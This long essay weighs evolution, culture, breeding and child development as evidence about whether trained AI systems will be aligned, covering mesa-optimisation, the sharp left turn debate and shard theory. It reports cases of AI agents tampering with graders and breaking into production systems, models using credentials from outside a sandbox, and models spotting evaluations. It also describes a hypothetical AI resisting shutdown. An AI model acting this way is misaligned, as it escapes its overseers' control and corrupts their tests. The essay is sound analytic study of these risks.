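# Evolution, brains, markets and institutions as evidence about AI alignment

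## What a natural system can and cannot show about AI

AI alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend. People who try to predict how well-aligned future systems will be often reason from natural ones, such as evolution, children acquiring values as they grow up, and firms and markets, whose ends no single person chose. The best-known argument of this kind starts from the fact that evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, yet many of them use contraception. Does this show anything about the goals an AI system will have after training?

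### Training and selection

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it by searching for good parameter values rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) gives the example of telling cats from dogs. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels amounts to 30,000 numbers, which the network has to turn into a 0 for a dog or a 1 for a cat. A cost function measures how wrong its answers are. Gradient descent, the standard way to reduce this error, adjusts each parameter in the direction that lowers it on the training data. Reinforcement learning suits tasks where no correct answers are supplied. The system acts, some of its actions earn reward, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely.

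In biology, the rough counterpart of the loss function is inclusive genetic fitness, meaning how well an organism spreads copies of its genes through its own offspring and through relatives. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) compares the two. It distinguishes the outer process that shapes a system (the "base optimizer") from the inner process of learning or planning that the system does for itself (the "mesa-optimizer"). Gradient descent is an outer process. If the network it produces comes to search for plans that score well by some standard, that search is an inner process, and its standard may differ from the one the developers used in training. Most organisms, plants for example, only carry out routines that selection has built into them. Humans plan, but they seldom plan for the frequency of their genes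 in the population. Hubinger and colleagues offer the decision not to have children as a possible example of human goals differing from genetic fitness.

### Four uses of an analogy

How much a natural system matters for AI depends on the purpose of the comparison. People use natural cases to prove that something can happen, to estimate how often it happens, to apply a known mechanism to a new setting, or to get ideas worth testing.

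A natural system can show that something is possible without closely resembling an AI. Humans, for example, are a counterexample to the claim that selection for an outcome always produces a creature that wants that outcome. Hubinger and colleagues claimed little more than this. In a footnote, they call the evolutionary case an "evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and add that they do not expect it to withstand intense scrutiny. Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts the argument in this weak form.

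Estimating a frequency requires a set of comparable cases. An insurer who knows how many houses in a town burned down last year can price a policy on another house there, because that house is similar to the ones already counted. The same exercise for AI would list every case in which an outer process produced an inner one with goals, then count how many of the inner processes kept to the outer standard. Human evolution is one such case. Whether dog breeding or raising a child also belongs on the list is disputed, and the list is so short that adding either would change the rate.

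A mechanism can be transferred from one system to another only if its causes are present in both. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) describes the philosopher Mary Hesse's formal version of this requirement. In the familiar system, the shared features must cause the feature one hopes to infer, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of causes operate in the other system.

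Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, show how closely an AI system must match a natural one for the comparison to hold. They imagine a lineage of copies of one AI agent, each choosing between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct. The environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and the rule in 20%, and the rewarded action is the same for every copy in a generation. Copies that choose the rewarded action reproduce, and the others leave no descendants. An individual copy does best by always choosing the task, since it then succeeds 80% of the time, but a lineage of such copies dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule. If a share p of the copies chooses the task, the lineage's long-run growth depends on 0.8 log p + 0.2 log(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.8. Each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but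 the lineage outgrows every other mixture in the long run.

So selection can favour a disposition that is not the best one for the individual that has it. But this result depends on a shared environment, all-or-nothing reproduction and exact population shares, and Brennan and colleagues note that the best division can change if any of these conditions is relaxed. The result also depends on copying some individuals and removing others. A developer who keeps the agents that pass a test and deletes the rest is doing something similar, but gradient descent on a single network does not work this way. Brennan and colleagues' experiments on small neural networks suggest that the training target and the retention of experience both affect what a network learns, but they say this does not establish that the same mechanisms operate in deployed language models, the systems behind chatbots.

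How closely two systems resemble each other matters least when the comparison only suggests an experiment. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembles the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, observed that metal points attract the fluid, and wondered whether they would attract lightning too. "Let the experiment be made," he wrote. The experiment would have settled the matter even if his list had been poor. Hubinger and colleagues describe an AI example that is as easy to test. A researcher rewards an agent for reaching the door in mazes where every door happens to be red, then puts it in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. This is a distribution shift, a change between the situations in training and those the system meets later. Running the agent shows whether it heads for the door or for something red.

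### How far one case can move a belief

Calling a conclusion plausible can mean that it deserves investigation or that it has a certain probability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises distinguishing the two meanings. Few people in this debate deny that the human case deserves investigation. They disagree about how probable the conclusion is, and some invented numbers can illustrate where they disagree.

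Suppose someone begins at 50% on the claim that trained AIs acquire goals that fail in new situations. How far the human case should move them depends on two further figures: how likely it was that humans would turn out as they did if the claim about AI is true, and how likely if it is false. Put these at 90% and 30%. Bayes's rule then gives

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 75%.

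If the 30% rises to 80% and everything else stays the same, the result is 0.45 / 0.85, or about 53%, so the human case barely changes the initial belief of 50%. If both figures are 90%, belief stays at 50%. The title of Pope (2023), *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, describes this second situation, though the claim it disputes is more specific. That claim is Nate Soares's prediction that an AI's abilities will at some point spread quickly to new domains while its alignment does not.

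The disputes over evolution and AI are largely disputes about that second figure. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* gives one reason to set it at 80%. It argues that no set of genes could specify an adult who reliably wants some highly abstract goal whatever the environment, so evolution's failure to produce one is very weak evidence about what happens when developers train the "brain" itself. On this view, humans would have drifted away from fitness however well AI training works. Someone who prefers 30% thinks the drift came from a feature that evolution and training share, which is that selecting by results does not determine which goals produce those results. A difference between the two processes therefore changes the figure only if it bears on why human goals diverged, so the fact that one runs on cells and the other on chips does not change it by itself.

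People also need to agree on how to describe the human case before they can give it a probability. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* complicates this by arguing that selection spreads heritable traits, not the DNA molecule as such. Most people want a future with people much like themselves in it, and the industrial civilisation they built brought a population explosion, so by that measure humans are at least partly aligned with fitness. A commenter replies that baby production is easy to measure, and that people do far better than chance at it but far worse than they could. If that is fair, humans have partly diverged from fitness, which supports a prediction of partly misaligned AI more than a prediction of AI whose goals have no relation to its training.

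### Objections to arguing this way, and replies

Some critics object to the general use of analogies in discussions of AI risk. *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (Barnett, 2024) lists ten, including a superior alien species, nuclear weapons and an engineered virus. Barnett argues that people keep mistaking these analogies for arguments, and that speakers often intend them as arguments, which gives audiences the impression of a specific and credible model of AI where there is none. Barnett also thinks the analogies are chosen selectively. For example, Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, repeated a comparison to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small but may tear off your face as an adult. Barnett asks why the comparison uses a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever. Barnett accepts evolution as an illustration that misalignment is logically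 possible, but sees no reason to think it a better guide to what is plausible than within-lifetime learning, which is what one brain learns between birth and death. Estimating a base rate requires looking for all the relevant cases, including those that weaken the analogy.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, responds to this kind of criticism by arguing that nobody can explain or even think about anything without comparison. A listener told that AI runs on computer chips will draw on past experience of things that run on chips, some of it helpful and some misleading. Physics textbooks liken electromagnetic fields to shaking strings. Byrnes says we should ask whether the comparison makes a specific point and whether that point is right. This seems correct as a defence of using analogy to explain things. It gives less support for moving from "an AI could turn out like the chimpanzee" to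 "it probably will", and the golden retriever is a problem for that stronger claim.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* raises a different objection, that broad comparisons once had some value but have lost it. Most wars have fewer than a million casualties, so that is a reasonable starting assumption about the next one. But it would be absurd to conclude from this that the Russo-Ukrainian war has had fewer than a million, because almost any direct evidence about that war outweighs a fact about wars in general. By the same reasoning, evolution may have been a fair guide to AI in 2005, but researchers can now watch how trained systems behave on unfamiliar inputs.

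If, to use more invented numbers, the results of tests on AI systems were twenty times as likely if the worrying claim is false as if it is true, they alone would lower a belief of 50% to about 5%. Adding the human case would raise it to 13% on the generous figures of 90% and 30%, but would barely change it on the figures of 90% and 80%. This result depends on whether the tests deserve a factor of twenty. Casualty reports are about the war in question, whereas these tests are about current models, and much of the worry is about considerably more capable systems. For those systems, today's AI is also only a reference class, though a much closer one than the human species.

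In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) examine the evidence offered in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They have a stake in the debate, since they run an AI company, Mechanize, and they begin by noting that their critics expect their work to destroy the world. In the chapter with the book's main argument for misalignment, they found roughly 800 words of dialogue between two aliens, over 1,400 words of stories about an imaginary AI company, and effectively no empirical research on whether current training produces alien motives. They argue that if a theory makes predictions only about future superintelligence, no present observation can count against it. They also argue that gradient descent controls every parameter of a network, while natural selection reaches the brain only through the genome, so evolution is more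 like training a procedure that then trains a network.

Barnett and colleagues cite as direct evidence the millions of people who use AI every day, in situations its training never covered, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. S.K., a forum commenter who answered the essay point by point, responds that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so a model would gain nothing by trying. The arithmetic above applies here too, because the absence of plots is evidence against the theory only to the extent that the theory made plots likely by now. If S.K. is right, this observation doesn't count against the theory, but it doesn't support it either.

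More evidence has appeared since that essay. Brennan and colleagues describe an evaluation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 in which about 1,200 agents, each with its own cybersecurity task in an isolated environment, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then took part in breaking into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open AI models. According to an independent investigation, much of the activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system rather than at the assigned tasks, though the investigators also documented refusals and restraint. The incident is the kind of evidence about trained AI systems that both sides say they want, but it does not amount to a plot against humanity or establish how the agents came to behave this way.

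Barnett and colleagues also use a parable to answer the suggestion that friendly AIs might only be acting friendly. In their example, a coworker brings homemade cookies to the office. This could be a plot to poison everybody, but Barnett and colleagues argue that nobody should think so without specific evidence. The comparison holds if an AI's friendliness is about as good evidence of its motives as a colleague's is. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it isn't, because developers train a chatbot repeatedly until it sounds friendly.

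S.K. considers Yudkowsky's love of metaphor an unfortunate habit that harms the reception of his arguments but doesn't make them less relevant. Max Harms, who works at Yudkowsky and Soares's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defends the habit. He says the book gives simple arguments and then spends many words on intuition because uninformed readers engage with that best. He cites an argument from the book's online supplement that doesn't rely on evolution. An AI that has learned to paint a barn red might have come to like smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, and any of these would get the barn painted.

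If the barn argument is sound, it remains sound without the human case, so criticizing only the analogy doesn't refute it. But the argument supports only the claim that training could produce any of several sets of motives. It doesn't show how probable each set is, and people usually want to use evolution to estimate those probabilities.

In the same exchange, Harms responds to a blogger who had argued that evolution involved no attempt to prevent the use of birth control, whereas developers deliberately train AI to behave well in a range of settings, including unfamiliar ones. Harms agrees that this difference is important and finds some hope in it, because people can anticipate new situations, while natural selection could not prepare anyone for condoms. But Harms questions whether developers will anticipate enough. Harms imagines, for example, a person uploaded to a computer who edits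 their own mind until they want only to do accounting, and estimates that approximately none of any language model's training bears on how to treat such a being.

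## Does human evolution predict a sudden jump in AI ability?

Whether developers can prepare an AI for unfamiliar situations depends partly on how quickly its abilities grow. If new abilities come one at a time, developers can study each and correct what goes wrong. Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, expects a more abrupt change, in which some team eventually builds an AI whose skills carry over so far beyond its training that it can master physics, bioengineering and psychology. He thinks its good behaviour will turn out to be shallow at the same moment.

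### Soares's argument

Soares argues that many different kinds of training, from many starting points, lead to the same general ability. In his view, accurate beliefs and workable plans help with any task, and the principles for forming them are as general as arithmetic, which works the same way whatever is being counted. Yudkowsky adds that training pushes systems toward accurate beliefs because false beliefs produce wrong predictions, which training corrects.

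As long as a system's behaviour in training looks right, Soares sees no comparable force pulling its goals towards those its developers prefer. A good planner could be planning for almost anything. He also expects growing ability to undo earlier training. In his example, an invented company trains AI systems in video games to let certain characters remove them from play, to avoid strip-mining the landscape and to answer moral questions correctly. The training works. Then one system becomes generally capable and can see that removal would stop it from getting what it wants. This gives it a reason to resist, which Soares expects to outweigh its trained habit of allowing removal.

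Soares's evidence that ability can arrive abruptly is the human species. On measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity, humans with machines far outperform every other animal, and they got there very suddenly by evolutionary standards. They learned to build rockets without many generations of natural selection for rocket engineering. They also got to the Moon without redesigning their own brains, so his prediction doesn't require an AI that rewrites itself. His evidence that alignment would fail to keep up is that people who understand genetic fitness still use condoms.

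Soares named in advance some observations that would not change his mind, such as language models answering moral questions as well as they answer other questions. He notes that chimpanzees follow human cues better than squirrels do, but that this hardly suggests a smarter chimpanzee would stop eating out of hunger and eat only for the sake of its genes. He expects scores on alignment tests to improve before the sharp left turn and to give people a false sense of security.

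He is less specific about what would change his mind. A technical understanding of intelligence could, and so could seeing AI pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp turn, but he doesn't say which thresholds and only hopes to recognise them. He admits that people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting until it is too late, and calls this inconvenient. His theory is also hard to test, because good results count for little and the results that would count against it are vague.

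### Pope's explanation of the human jump

Pope accepts that humans leapt ahead of other animals, but argues that the leap had a cause that AI training lacks. In most species, each generation learns a great deal but passes on only its genes, which selection changes slightly. Through culture, humans also pass some of what they learn to their children, who build on it.

Pope estimates how much difference this makes. Suppose a brain makes two learning updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years. One person's brain then makes about 1.2 billion updates per generation, while evolution takes a single step. If only 1 in 10,000 of the things people learn survives in culture, that leaves

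1,200,000,000 / 10,000 = 120,000

updates per generation, so culture moves roughly 100,000 times faster than genes.

This calculation counts steps, so it works only if a brain update is worth at least one evolutionary step. Pope thinks it is probably worth more, because brains seem to learn by a better method than natural selection. But a brain update changes some connections in one brain, whereas an evolutionary step selects among traits across a whole population. If an update were worth a ten-thousandth of an evolutionary step, culture would be only 12 times faster than evolution, and at a hundred-thousandth it would be barely faster. History shows that culture outpaces genes whatever the exact figure, but the size of the figure matters because Pope argues that evolution left an enormous reserve of learning unused and that AI developers have no such reserve.

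Developers put most of their computing power into one large training run, rather than running billions of learning steps, deleting the learner and then making one small change to its design. Pope doubts that OpenAI used as much computation to tune the design of GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, as it used for the final run. Researchers have tried shifting more of the learning to an inner process. In one method, the inner process used 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer one, but later researchers removed almost all of the inner process and got about the same performance.

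Developers usually train each new model from scratch, which seems to waste what earlier models learned, much as human learning was lost before culture passed it on. Pope replies that each leading model uses far more computation than the one before. If each used ten times as much as its predecessor, for illustration, all the earlier training runs together would use about 11% as much computation as the newest (1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on). Recovering that learning would help, but it would not greatly speed up progress.

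Pope illustrates the mistake he sees with a parable about cars. Someone warns that a new car might explode, because cars from a firm called EVO-Inc. sometimes did. Those cars exploded because the insane space clowns who ran EVO-Inc. used landmines as hubcaps. Pope says other carmakers have nothing to learn from this, because they can simply not use landmines. In his view, a developer would have to do something equally strange to repeat the human jump: give an inner learner billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, leave human values out of what that learner is trained on, and never intervene.

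Pope still thinks AI could progress very fast in two ways. AI systems could do AI research, with each better system speeding up work on the next. They could also gather their own training data, for example by running rapid cycles of biological experiments. He expects both kinds of progress to be less abrupt than the human jump and easier to study in advance. He also expects alignment methods to keep working, because methods developed for one kind of model have usually carried over to the next with ordinary engineering. He worries more about AI systems gathering their own data, because a model gets its values largely from its data.

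### Does anyone know why culture took off?

Pope's conclusion that there is no reason to cite evolution when forecasting AI progress depends on two conditions. We must understand what caused the human jump, and AI development must lack that cause. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, argues that the first condition fails because animals already had ways to pass on what they learned. Parents teach, offspring imitate, and beavers leave dams behind. In monkeys, about 10% of the neurons in two brain regions respond both when the animal acts and when it watches another perform the same action, which suggests a large capacity for copying. If passing on learning was so valuable, it is unclear why evolution had not already made more use of these abilities.

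Kulveit offers another explanation, that culture was a second evolutionary process. Once ideas spread from brain to brain faster than they died out, they began to evolve on their own, and this search led to fire, symbolic language and trade. To contrast this with Pope's account, Kulveit imagines a world where our ancestors could cast a powerful spell by repeating one exact 128-bit string. They could have had ample capacity to pass on knowledge and still lacked the string. Progress would then jump when somebody stumbled on it. Showing that developers use their computing power efficiently would not rule out a similar discovery in AI.

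A commenter answered Kulveit that imitation and dams are much weaker than speech as ways of passing on knowledge, and that Pope could say that animals don't improve on what earlier generations learned. This repair seems reasonable, but it changes the explanation. The important step becomes building on inherited knowledge, which takes more than the ability to transmit it.

Kulveit also questions the claim that AI has no comparable reserve. In 2023, someone could explain a new idea to GPT-4, but it would retain nothing in a new chat. Animals in Pope's account similarly lose what they have learned when they die, but the GPT-4 example doesn't show that AI loses anywhere near as much.

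Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objects to Pope's standard of evidence. Almost any two historical cases differ somewhat in their causes, so rejecting every comparison in which the mechanisms differ would mean rejecting most comparisons. Mowshowitz asks readers to imagine that human civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years and that people consciously tried to spread their genes. That history would surely have made a sharp left turn in AI seem less likely, and if so, the actual history must make one seem at least slightly more likely.

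Soares's argument works only if the human jump would have been unlikely without a general cause of such jumps. Pope puts the probability near 100% even without one, because he thinks the waste in evolution was enough to produce a jump by itself. He regards Mowshowitz's steady world as almost impossible, so in his view the fact that we don't live in it is almost no evidence for a general cause.

Mowshowitz seems right that the evidence can't be exactly zero, and Pope is right that it could be very small. Kulveit's objection matters because the strength of the evidence depends on how confident one is in Pope's explanation. Suppose someone gives that explanation a 50% chance of being correct, in which case the human jump would have been certain even without a general cause. If the explanation is wrong, they put the probability of a jump without a general cause at 30%. The overall probability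 of a jump without such a cause is then 65%. If a general cause would also have made the jump certain, a starting belief of 50% in such a cause rises to about 61% (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.65)). This modest increase concerns only the jump in ability, not the failure of alignment.

### Generating, selecting and building on ideas

Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but thinks Pope explains only part of human progress. Science needs people to generate and share ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them. Language models already handle a great deal of shared human knowledge, as Pope says, but Byrnes argues that the bigger change would come when AI can also judge ideas and keep building on the good ones without end.

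Byrnes rejects the suggestion that new experimental data is what limits an AI's progress. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics. They need no new data, because they can tell whether an idea makes sense. AI systems can do something similar with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, but no such program can check a military strategy or a business plan. Some scientists also learn far more than others from the same amount of measurement, because they have better judgment about what to measure and what the results mean.

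Byrnes therefore asks when AI will combine all three abilities in every field. The models available in early 2025 could revise their ideas within a conversation, but lasting corrections to what they knew required further training by their developers. Byrnes expected the transition to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

Byrnes also remarked that AI had not yet proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture on its own. That changed in 2026. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, 2026). In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of approximate computation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026)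 that a specialist who had worked on the conjecture for years said the proof contains a completely new construction. The same month, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found, without human input, the core of an algorithm that refutes a basic assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November.

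These results favour Soares and Byrnes on one point, that AI can go well beyond what people already knew and can start doing so within two years. They also fit Pope's view. In his 2023 reply to Mowshowitz, Pope wrote that AI systems can improve themselves furthest where good work is easy to recognise, as in board games and mathematical proofs, but that most important fields are not like this. Comparable results in a field without a reliable checker would be much stronger evidence for Byrnes's view.

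### The pace of progress in 2026

Other evidence comes from pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI released figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed them for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster.

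Soares would expect a sudden bend in a long trend, but this one may have an ordinary explanation. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of human research and spare computing power at once. If so, OpenAI had an unused reserve, but it was two years' work and nothing like the reserve Pope attributes to evolution.

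The measure is also incomplete, because pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Two broader indexes of AI capability show no matching bend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

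There is more direct evidence about the first of Pope's two routes, AI doing AI research. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing staff. According to Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

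The blogger nostalgebraist suggests a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, and AI agents were then too weak to have caused this. Anthropic's progress sped up by about the same amount in late 2025, so this may be the same improvement arriving later. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found no acceleration on one of its four measures, a set of coding tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such tasks. This slightly favours Pope, who expected gains to follow the training data rather than appear everywhere at once.

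A twofold or sevenfold change is also far smaller than Pope's factor of 100,000 for humans, but a much larger acceleration could begin with a change of that size. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says the key question is whether AI contributes enough to research to keep progress accelerating even with a fixed amount of computing power. He treats METR's findings as moderate evidence that it does.

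### Has alignment fallen behind?

Fast progress alone would not confirm Soares's prediction, because he also expects alignment to fail as ability spreads. Anthropic has tested whether its models respect boundaries by placing them in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate a program. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and the newer Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

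This favours Pope, because behaviour on the test improved a great deal from one model to the next, as one would expect if developers can fix such problems with ordinary engineering. But it is weak evidence against Soares, who predicted that test scores would improve before the turn. The models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in a British government test, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

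Suspicion of this kind makes it hard to tell from the test whether a model respects boundaries in general or only when it thinks somebody is checking. It doesn't show that the model would have behaved worse if it had felt unobserved, and a 3.1% rate of crossing boundaries is still better than 39%. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicts that as pretraining loss falls further, models will recognise tests more often and the main current methods of checking their alignment will work less well (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*).

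## Evolution, breeding or childhood: which best resembles how an AI acquires values?

If test results can't settle what a model values, it helps to know what kind of values training tends to produce. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares base their answer on the mismatch between genetic fitness and what people want. As Barnett and colleagues summarise the argument, it would have been hard to predict that humans would enjoy ice cream or that peacocks would grow large bright tails, and the preferences of a trained AI will be hard to predict for similar reasons.

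### Are humans a failure by evolution's standard?

Yudkowsky and Soares had made this argument for years before the book. Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) rejects its premise. Cannell counts copies of human genes, and on this measure humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape species. He adds that if intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, archaeologists should have found the ruins of earlier intelligent species that died out, and they have found none. This second point is weak, because there would also be no such ruins if humans were the only species ever to become that intelligent.

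Commenters objected that selection doesn't favour large populations. A gene that gives its carriers slightly more offspring than their neighbours, but slightly lowers everyone's fertility, spreads through the whole species even if the species then dies out. A gene with the opposite effects disappears, although it would have made the population larger. Selection therefore favours genes that raise their own share of the population, and people pass up chances to raise the share of their own genes. Cannell replies that humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure, whereas the AI disaster people fear would be a total failure.

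Cannell is judging the species, while his critics are judging individuals. Which matters for AI depends on how many systems hold power. If many do, and each is at least slightly inclined towards human welfare, Cannell expects their other aims to cancel out. If one system suddenly took over, the outcome would depend on its values alone. He compares this to a single medieval person gaining magical control of the world, and gives a 50% to 90% chance that the result would still score reasonably well on genetic fitness. He accepts that this leaves a high risk of disaster.

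Katja Grace uses a broader standard in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024). She argues that natural selection favours whatever keeps existing, whether or not it is made of genes, and that humans may do very well at this if they settle other galaxies. But one commenter pointed out that survival is useful for almost any aim, so we should expect creatures with all sorts of aims to want it. An AI that was very good at surviving would meet Grace's standard without doing anything its developers intended.

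### A fresh training run, and a surprised designer

Pope has a different objection. Each brain starts learning at birth, from the world around it, so nobody alive today learned their habits on the ancient savanna and then carried them into the modern world. Ancient and modern humans are therefore two training runs of much the same learning system on different data. On this account, people like ice cream because they have eaten it and their brains rewarded them for it, so a developer who doesn't want an AI to acquire some taste can avoid rewarding that taste.

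If Pope is right, ice cream is not an example of a finished system going wrong after a distribution shift. But somebody still has to choose the rewards, and it is unclear how well they can predict how those rewards will shape a learner.

Byrnes largely accepts Pope's criticism and builds a new story around this problem. He imagines a demigod called Ev who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants each of them to spread their genes. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and some sensible inborn drives, such as an aversion to injury and a liking for sweet food. She tests the design in Africa, adjusts it, and leaves. In this version, Ev stands for the programmers and one human lifetime for an AI's training.

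When Ev returns in 2025, people are taking Ozempic because they dislike the hunger she gave them. She gave them a drive for novelty so that they would explore their surroundings, but they stay indoors and explore video games. Some care intensely about the position of Jupiter. Hardly anybody wants to spread their genes for its own sake. If they did, men would bid their life savings to become sperm donors. Ev knew from her tests that people lacked this desire, but it mattered little until they could remake their surroundings. Their behaviour then moved much further from what she had designed it for.

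Byrnes considers the objection that Ev is rather stupid and that many of her surprises were predictable. He hopes AI programmers will do better, but he expects some of them to reason poorly about the drives they install. He takes more seriously the objection that Ev was away for 100,000 years, while developers can watch their systems as they run. The story therefore applies best to AI systems that learn and invent for long periods with little supervision. It makes the comparison with AI closer, but it doesn't add a second case because it draws on the same single history as the original argument.

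### Breeders who keep correcting

An animal breeder looks at every litter and decides which animals will produce the next one. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that breeding is a better comparison for AI training than natural selection, because developers can shape training deliberately. He thought humans bred to be friendly and willing to accept correction would quite likely have both traits across the range of human behaviour we see today. If the smartest of the friendly humans carefully ran the breeding programme throughout, he thought it might fail only at a level of ability far beyond ours.

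Dogs are a real example of selective breeding. A January 2026 essay on LessWrong reports that, after thousands of years with people, dogs have smaller adrenal glands than wolves and lower resting levels of cortisol, a stress hormone. Seeing a human face also makes them release a lot of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and most of those that do were bred for aggression. With both the gentle and the aggressive breeds, breeders got roughly what they selected for.

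A dog-like superintelligence might still be unsafe, according to the essay. It might love having owners and still decide to make better ones, who would play with it and care for it more than any human could, and push humanity aside in the process. Breeding is also slow, because the breeder has to wait for a useful variation to appear, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly. And a language model can describe in detail what people want from a companion, an idea that no dog genome contains, though the essay notes that a model can understand what its developers want without acting on it.

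A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered the breeding argument with the example of a tiger's coat. A tiger's prey have trouble telling orange from green, so a coat that hides the tiger from them can look bright orange to humans. Selection acted only on what the prey could see. He argued that training likewise shapes an AI only in ways that developers know how to test, and that an AI can vary in many more ways than a dog can. Even in dogs, breeding pugs for flat faces also gave them breathing trouble.

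A critic replied that neural networks tend to learn simple functions that fit their data, which limits how they might behave in untested situations. The danger is then that developers choose data for which the simplest fit is not what they meant. This seems a better description of the problem, and one that researchers can study. Pugs illustrate a separate limit on Christiano's argument, since people kept breeding them despite their obvious breathing trouble.

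### Shard theory, step by step

Breeding changes the next generation, while training changes the network itself, much as experience changes a person's brain. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope built shard theory on this resemblance. They think human values consist of many shards, which are learned influences on decisions that become active in certain contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, a Berkeley research centre where Turner worked, uses a friend's smile as an example.

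Suppose a child visits a friend and tells a joke, and the friend smiles. The smile triggers a reward in the child's brain, which then strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit and thinking of a joke. This process is called credit assignment. Next time the child is with the friend, jokes come to mind more easily. After many such episodes, seeing or thinking of the friend makes the child favour plans that include them. The brain has also been learning to predict the world, so it now has a concept of the friend as a person, and this learned tendency, or shard, can attach to that concept rather than to the reward.

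This would explain why most people would refuse to press a button that gave them enormous pleasure and killed everybody else. They judge the button by the values they already have, which concern other people. Pope is glad that humans don't simply pursue reward, because an AI that did would probably seize control of its own reward signal as soon as it could.

In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023), Pope said that the brain learns mostly by predicting its next sensory inputs, and that a smaller amount of reward learning directs what it has learned. Developers likewise add a smaller amount of reinforcement learning after a language model's pretraining. Pope also wants to copy the way humans acquire values, because nobody can list everything that matters about those values. He compares this to copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the colours more exactly, but a painter may also reproduce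 the texture or the smell of the paint, even if nobody thought to ask for them.

Pope adds that there are billions of people to learn from but only one human species. These people are not independent cases, however, since nearly all of them have similar reward circuits and grow up among other humans. Pope admits that this limits what one can infer from them, but he thinks the problem is worse for evolution. In one discussion, he put about 66% of the weight on individual human learning when judging how training shapes goals, and about 4% on evolution.

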